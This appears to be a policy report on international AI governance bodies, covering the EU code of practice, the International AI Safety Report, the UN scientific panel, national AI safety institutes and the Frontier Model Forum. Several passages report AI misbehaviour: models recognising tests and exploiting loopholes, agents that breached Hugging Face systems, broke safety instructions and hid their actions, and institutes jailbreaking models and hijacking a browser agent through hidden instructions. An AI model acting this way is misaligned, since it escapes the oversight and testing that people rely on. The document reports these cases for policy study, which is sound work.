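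The code's broad wording leaves much open to interpretation. One of its commitments requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that commitment, with a detailed checklist. The report explains that the part defining the four responsibilities needed the most clarification.

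Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

Signing helps a developer show that it complies, but only following an approved standard creates a legal presumption that it does. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. That leaves developers free to write their own, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do through the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

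## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The drafters of Europe's code of practice had to tell AI developers how to manage risks that scientists still disagree about. Two international efforts now summarize the evidence on those risks. The International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned, has appeared in two full editions since January 2025, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Unlike the IPCC, neither lets governments approve the text line by line.

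### From Bletchley to a yearly report

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a report on the state of the science. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in a government press release that she had commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, just before a third in Paris.

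*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) counts the report among the summits' early successes, along with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading companies promised in Seoul that by the Paris summit they would present their plans for managing severe risks. The regular schedule helped, because a company with nothing to show in Paris would have looked bad. But the summits had no permanent staff, and each host set its own agenda. Velasco and colleagues, who include Bengio and two Google DeepMind employees, wanted a small standing secretariat and a core track on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it.

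The summits drifted away from safety. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts the speeches of two US vice presidents. Kamala Harris promised at the 2023 summit to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while J. D. Vance said in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The next host, India, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The International AI Safety Report kept its focus on safety, probably because it had its own staff and a government willing to house them.

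### Who has the last word on the Safety Report

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a team of more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and nonprofit research groups. None gives a frontier developer as an employer. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a complete draft then goes to three sets of reviewers:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) nominate
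- 24 senior advisers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is likely to become
- 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The writers decide which comments to act on, and Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for the result. The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, so they cannot delete a sentence as an IPCC delegate can. But no government has to endorse the text. Under its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or the governments that supported it.

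The review is also harder to check than the IPCC's. The Safety Report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments, so outsiders cannot see what OpenAI or a government asked the writers to change. Some organizations had people among both the writers and the reviewers. For example, one chapter lead came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also appears among the reviewers. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, keeps the two roles separate.

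The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British government owns the report's copyright. In Guston's terms, the UK is the most important principal, since it could end the project far more easily than any other government. The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition but is not among the 29 countries behind the second, so the report lacks an endorsement from the country where most frontier developers are based. The US absence did not delay the text, because no nominee has a veto.

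### What the 2026 edition concluded

Bengio and colleagues published the second edition on 3 February 2026. They found good evidence for some harms, such as AI-generated scams and help with cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons was less settled. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build one. But nobody knew how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would still stop a novice. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence came mostly from laboratory studies, modeling and theory.

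They also found that testing a model before release had become less reliable. Models more often recognized that they were being tested, and more often exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of their risk management was still voluntary.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act only after the harm has occurred. The report cannot resolve this dilemma, because how much evidence is enough depends on what a society is willing to risk.

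### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution in August 2025. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The compromise was vague and did not explain how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide such rules, including the conflict-of-interest policy.

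The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. No country has more than two members, so the United States and China have only four between them, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Bengio co-chairs this body too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

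The panel must produce an annual summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations, and it may add shorter briefs on particular topics. The panel's work covers opportunities as well as risks, but the resolution excludes military AI. UN staff organize the work without directing it, and neither the UN nor its member states approve the findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, for money and other help.

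| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers, who comment on the draft | Appoint the members, then have no say over the text |
| Last word | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Main support | UK government | Voluntary donors and UN staff |
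| Main output by December 2026 | An interim report, two full editions, two short updates | A preliminary report and a brief on one incident |

The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. Its wider scope let it cover harms that the second Safety Report left out. For example, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, told patients they had received intravenous "insecticides" instead of antibiotics. The panel found that frontier model developers largely design the tests of their own products and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. Safety assurance therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence on whether they work.

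Governments are supposed to discuss these findings at the Global Dialogue. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which gave delegates less than a week with the report. The founding resolution calls for a summary of the discussion by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement, so the meeting could not bind anyone. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

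### Assessing models that change within months

The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete an assessment. The UN panel's preliminary report cites a finding that leading AI systems can complete certain software tasks whose length has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times as long between annual reports. METR, a research group that measures this, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

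Both bodies have tried to shorten the delay. The second Safety Report covers evidence published up to December 2025 and appeared about two months later. Two short updates also came out between editions. The first, in October 2025, attributed much of the recent progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. The second, in November, covered safeguards and found that skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time with ten tries.

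Bengio's team also narrowed the second edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to leave those subjects to the UN panel. The team added forecasts, and four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. The scenarios were a sensible addition because they should stay useful for longer than a table of test scores.

The United Nations presents its scientific panel as "designed to move with the technology". The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It saved time partly by postponing checks that make an assessment credible, such as wider consultation with outside experts, which it left until after publication. Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs get even less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

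The first brief shows why the panel might accept that drawback. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its analysis on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident exposed lapses in basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

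In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. By September, Bengio was saying that the three conditions for it (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had all been present together in a real system. The two statements are less contradictory than they sound because the term is defined differently in the two documents. In the Safety Report, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, while in the panel's brief it covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Even so, an official who had read only the February summary would have been badly prepared for the events of the summer.

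The brief also shows an advantage of keeping governments away from the text. It examines a named American company's failure within months. Under the IPCC's rules, a single government could have objected to every sentence about that company.

### Who has used the findings

The clearest link to a law is indirect. In June 2025 a group of academics advising California's governor published a report on frontier AI policy that cites the first Safety Report. The state's legislature then credited the group's principles in SB 53, a law of September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. But Bommasani helped write both reports, so the ideas may have spread through the people involved as much as through the Safety Report itself.

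Researchers have used the Safety Report more directly. A 2025 conference in Singapore based its list of safety research priorities on the first edition, and the UN panel cites the second edition, including its finding about developer goodwill.

Any effect on companies is harder to show. No frontier developer seems to have publicly attributed a change in its safety policy to the Safety Report. The summits deserve more of the credit for the 12 safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted, because leading companies had promised such frameworks at Seoul in May 2024, eight months before the report's first full edition.

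The UN panel has had less time. When Secretary-General António Guterres launched its preliminary report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This coverage shows that the findings reached people, but by December 2026 no law or company policy appeared to be based on them.

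### One assessment or several

A single assessment would give governments one text to argue from, as the IPCC does, instead of letting each government quote whichever of two suits it. It would also spare the few experts who can do this work from doing it twice. But a second assessment gives some protection if a funder leaves or one body makes a mistake, and the Safety Report and the UN panel divide their subjects reasonably.

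They are not very independent of each other, though. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, at least two of the Safety Report's senior advisers (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence, but he thinks no institution works to bring AI scientists to agreement where they still differ. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to do this. It drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and AI researchers already trust it. He suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views. His two sample topics are technical questions that matter for law: which tests of AI models are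 good enough for a regulator to rely on, and whether the computing power used in training is a sensible way to decide which models a law should cover.

Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed. He expects people to object that policy is not the conference's job and that AI researchers are too divided to agree. He replies to the second objection that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. That seems right for questions such as which tests are reliable. The proposal is weaker as a way to coordinate action, because governments and civil society would have no formal part in it and so would have little reason to feel bound by the researchers' conclusions. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for money, and many of its attendees work for them. Bommasani believes that conflict-of-interest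 rules like those the conference uses for reviewing papers could handle these conflicts.

### Disagreement about severe risks

Bommasani also concedes that experts seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes. Critics of the IPCC have argued that it concentrates on expected outcomes with numerical estimates because those are easiest to agree on. In AI, experts also disagree most about the extreme risks.

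The Safety Report avoids some of this by describing disagreements openly, for example among economists about jobs. The UN panel also has a mandate to document disagreement, but its preliminary report offers only a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Readers cannot tell whether two members or fifteen doubted a given sentence about loss of control. Both bodies could fix this with little effort by privately asking each author how likely a few severe outcomes are and publishing the spread of answers.

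Neutral wording can also hide who is responsible for AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. He worries that governments will copy the definition into their policies. The criticism applies less to the rest of the preliminary report, where the panel notes that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

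### Authors and evidence from the labs

Governments negotiating the UN panel widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of its 40 members have their main job at such companies in the United States. People in industry know things about building and testing models that academics often don't. But they usually cannot reveal their employer's unpublished results, the information outsiders most lack, and their employer may care how the panel words a finding. Companies could contribute most of the same knowledge by serving as reviewers, as they do for the Safety Report, particularly if their comments were public.

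Even a panel made up entirely of independent academics would rely on developers' own accounts of their models until somebody else could test them. The Safety Report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and 11 of the 12 language models in its table of current systems have one.

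## National AI safety institutes and their international network

AI safety institutes give governments evidence about AI models so that they don't have to rely on developers alone. The UK and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026, when it was renamed. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

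### How an institute gets hold of a model

Neither government created its institute by law, so neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the American institute by the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress did not authorize it by then.

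The institutes' access to models depends on agreements with the companies. In June 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the UK early access to their models, but ten months later Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the UK institute test a model before release. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that a spokesperson confirmed the two older agreements continued under updated terms. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

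According to NIST's announcement of the new agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what it can do, including tasks the safeguards would normally block. Some testing can take place on classified systems, and experts from other agencies may take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", meaning the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

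### One test from access to publication

In the autumn of 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but their report is an unusually full public account of how such a test works.

Anthropic gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period before its release. The institutes examined four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with others already on the market.

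| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| AI development tasks | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |

In the hacking tests, the American team found the new model slightly worse than its best rival, while the British team found it better. The teams had used different challenges, so neither was wrong, but an official who saw only one result could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the model was a step forward.

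Both teams got past the safeguards without much trouble. The Americans used tricks that were already public, and most of them worked.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October after deciding under its own safety policy that the model needed no stricter protections. At most, the institutes informed that decision. The public learned about the weak safeguards four weeks later, when the institutes published their findings on 19 November. The institutes called the results preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a verdict that the model was safe.

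A later test did lead to a fix. In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a web browser for its user. CAISI's staff then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a method of tricking the agent into following hidden instructions could take over the computer session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute meanwhile sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

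Developers have good reason to welcome help with flaws they can fix. But a test may reveal a dangerous ability that a developer cannot remove without making the model less useful. Neither institute can stop the release of such a model, and a developer that expected an institute to campaign against its product could stop sharing models.

The UK institute publishes many of its results in a form that protects individual companies. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, pooled tests of more than 30 models without identifying which model did what. The institute's experts had broken the safeguards of every system they tried, though one recent model had taken them about 40 times as long to break as another released six months earlier. Anonymizing the results probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also removes most of the public pressure that a bad result might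 create.

### New names, and one government in charge

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had worked mainly on severe risks from the start, so much of its research continued as before, and some of it expanded. Later that year the institute launched a fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

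The US AI Safety Institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and declared that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards had always been voluntary. Lutnick told the new center to work with companies on testing and to assess foreign AI systems. He also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome" regulation abroad, which makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests.

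CAISI's public reports soon reflected the new priorities. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The finding may well be right, but readers abroad had reason to discount it because Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

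*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In the autumn, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". In November, the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls the center "tiny" and adds that it has no permanent leader.

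The center no longer publishes its measurements of particular models, but it still invites public comment on how to measure dangers. On 24 November it requested comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than without one (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

Other parts of the US government have also taken over some of the work of assessing models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the developer to give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of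 the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-sponsored research centers such as MITRE as independent assessors. These centers have the advantage of not relying on developers for money, but they do depend on the agencies whose work they would be checking.

In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a nonprofit called the Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce the most important ones.

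A national AI safety institute answers politically only to the government of the day, which supplies all of its public money and authority. A minister can therefore change its name and purpose by announcement. At the Health Effects Institute, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency shares the funding with industry and cannot suppress a finding. AI developers have some leverage over an institute because they can withdraw their models, but this did not prevent the changes in 2025. Developers had little reason to resist, since they kept an official contact who understood their products. The government also kept its information. Outsiders who had relied on the published results lost the most and had no means of objecting.

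### The network and its joint tests

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of institutes. The network began work in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not join the network.

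At its founding, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places the change in a wider trend. The new name is clumsy but fairly accurate, because the members' joint work is mostly measurement.

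They have published three joint exercises.

| Date | Testers | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, answering accurately from a supplied text, and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the US, led by Singapore | Two models that anyone can download | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering five areas such as violent crime, privacy and resistance to attack |
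| July 2025 | All members except the US, led by Singapore and the UK | A mix of downloadable and private models | Agents that might leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

In the first exercise, a pilot, the teams found that results could change with small differences in method or with the techniques used to make a large model cheaper to run. Two institutes could therefore run the same test on nominally the same model and report different scores.

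The second exercise tested models in languages ranging from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards varied in strength by language and tended to be slightly weaker outside English. To save time, the testers had another AI model judge whether each answer was safe. People then checked the answers and did not always agree with the AI judge, whose reliability varied. Literal translation also caused trouble, because a prompt that describes a plausible crime in one country may make little sense in another. A single institute working in English would probably have missed most of these problems.

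The third exercise focused even more on method because testing agents was so new. An agent takes many steps to finish a task, so testers have to decide how many attempts to allow, which tools to supply, and whether to count an agent that fails through incompetence as safe. The exercises were better at finding why testers disagreed than at measuring how much they usually disagree. There is not yet a standard margin of error for comparing two institutes' results.

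The members turned some of these lessons into their first joint guidance, which they completed around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, keep results comparable and log what happened. A test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless.

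### Why measurement suits the network

The network's members disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they can use the same measurements. CSIS compares a shared set of definitions to a measuring stick. One government might accept a model that another would restrict, but both could cite the same score to explain their decisions. A common test is therefore a boundary object, like the greenhouse gas inventory.

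A shared testing method is one of the few products that nearly everyone involved has reason to want. Developers would rather prepare for one good test than ten slightly different ones, and small institutes can borrow methods they could not have developed alone. Repeating a test in several countries, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force has separate teams implement the same specification, can also expose faults in the test before any government writes it into law.

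Developers have asked for something similar. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Their support is encouraging, but it is easy for a company to favor better measurement in general, and it may still object to a particular test that its own model fails.

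Comparability also has limits, because developers may train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on tests they have seen. A government therefore needs some tests that nobody else knows. The American center's first joint product with the data company Scale AI is DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they mostly answered even when they had recognized that a question could be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions remain secret, which keeps the test useful but prevents outsiders from checking it. Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so one developer now partly owns a company that helps the government test all of them.

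The Canadian institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive questions and successful attacks. This is a sensible compromise, but institutes could also share the withheld material with one another so that at least one other government checks each result.

### Weak access, uneven capacity and few outsiders

Joint exercises have relied heavily on models that anyone can download, because testers do not need permission to use them. The most capable models are usually private, and the network has no right to test them. Each institute must negotiate its own access, and a developer that trusts the British institute may see no reason to share an unreleased model with nine other governments. The European Union is an exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses.

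The members also differ greatly in what they can do. The UK institute has reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. France joined four existing public bodies under one name instead of creating a new organization. The French institute's published advice for evaluators who are short of time and money is to decide first what choice the test will inform, then start with a quick version to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* reports that each government interprets for itself what its institute is for. A network like this can share methods fairly easily but will struggle to divide up urgent work, since only a few members could do the most difficult parts.

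Civil society has a small role. Advocacy groups attended the 2026 meeting in Seoul, and the American institute began with a consortium of more than 200 organizations, including universities, nonprofits and companies. Consortium members could help write guidance, but they did not appoint the institute's leaders or decide what it published, so they could do nothing when the reports stopped. Civil society's absence from these decisions also affects what the institutes measure, since a union or a patients' group might choose different subjects than the government does. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the first subject for their joint work.

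CSIS warned before the network's first meeting that the G7, the OECD, the UN and the International Organization for Standardization were already competing for the time of the few officials who understand AI testing. The overlap has grown since, and SAFA, the standards body that three American developers are planning, could add to it. The network can best avoid duplicating other forums' work by sticking to practical testing, which most of them do not do.

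### Countries outside the network

China is the most important absentee, because most of the leading developers outside the United States are based there. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with the UN Secretary-General attending. The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and is not part of the UN system.

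The countries that signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization promised to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). So far, the organization has mainly emphasized helping developing countries use AI. President Xi Jinping promised them 5,000 training places over five years when he opened the conference where the organization was founded.

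In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. They found that WAICO would admit any sovereign state regardless of its political values and would put development first, a combination that no established global body offered. They rated the network of safety institutes as having the narrowest membership of the 15. They gave WAICO one point out of five for its organizational structure because nobody had specified its budget, secretariat or voting rules. WAICO now has signatories and a founding text, but the public accounts of the signing do not explain who will pay for it or how it will make decisions, and they do not mention testing models.

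For now, WAICO and the network do such different things that a country could sensibly join both. But each side may come to dismiss the other's evidence as propaganda. A joint test of one downloadable Chinese model and one downloadable American model, with published methods, would be an easy way to start building trust, since neither side would have to reveal secrets.

A different group of governments asked for something stronger in September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from Europe, Africa, Asia, Australia and Canada made three requests:

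1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

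The published list of signatories names 20 countries and the European Commission, and remains open to others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries a day later. The United States and China are missing, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out. France, Japan, South Korea and the UK are also missing, so only half of the network's ten members signed the original text. Kazakhstan signed both the call and the WAICO agreement.

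The call would address the network's main weakness, which is that developers can refuse to be tested. But the signatories ask companies to adopt "mandatory" testing without saying who would compel them, and no signatory promises to pass a law. Most frontier developers are based in the two countries that did not sign. The signatories could probably exert the most pressure through their markets, since a developer that wants to sell its models in Germany, Canada and Singapore would find it hard to ignore a test that all three required.

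## The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

AI safety institutes can test only the models that developers agree to show them. Developers also share some safety information with one another, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that admits only companies. Most of its members also belong to the Partnership on AI, an older and much broader group that also includes universities, charities and campaigners. Members' fees pay for the Forum, while companies supply about half of the Partnership's income.

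### A forum of six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year (*Our mission*). The models of xAI and the leading Chinese developers probably meet that definition, but none of these companies had joined by June 2026.

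Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the directors work on policy or public affairs for their companies. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, a small fraction of the British AI Security Institute's budget. US tax law classes the Forum with trade associations. It has a policy against lobbying, but its statements to government can come close to it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific policies, but in the same statement he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

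The Forum also supports the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with $12 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Developers, regulators and academics can all use it. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own organization now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their models.

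The Forum's technical reports explain how developers can assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. A shorter paper from March 2025 sorts information from biological safety tests into what developers should publish, what they should show only to trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Detailed results could help an attacker, so some secrecy is sensible, but the companies were deciding how much the public should learn about their own products.

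### How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum began with informal briefings. It alerted researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI reported on people misusing its models. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what rivals could tell each other, and all six companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

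The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In outline, the agreement works like this:

1. A company learns something in one of three categories: a flaw in a model, such as a new jailbreak; a threat, such as a group trying to break into a developer's systems; or a "capability of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.
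2. The company decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary.
3. The information goes through a confidential channel to other members, and the Forum tries to reach the teams that are working on that problem. The channel's legal and technical rules are supposed to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law.
4. The recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. They may, for example, improve their tests, strengthen safeguards, prepare for incidents, or create training data that fixes a known safety gap.

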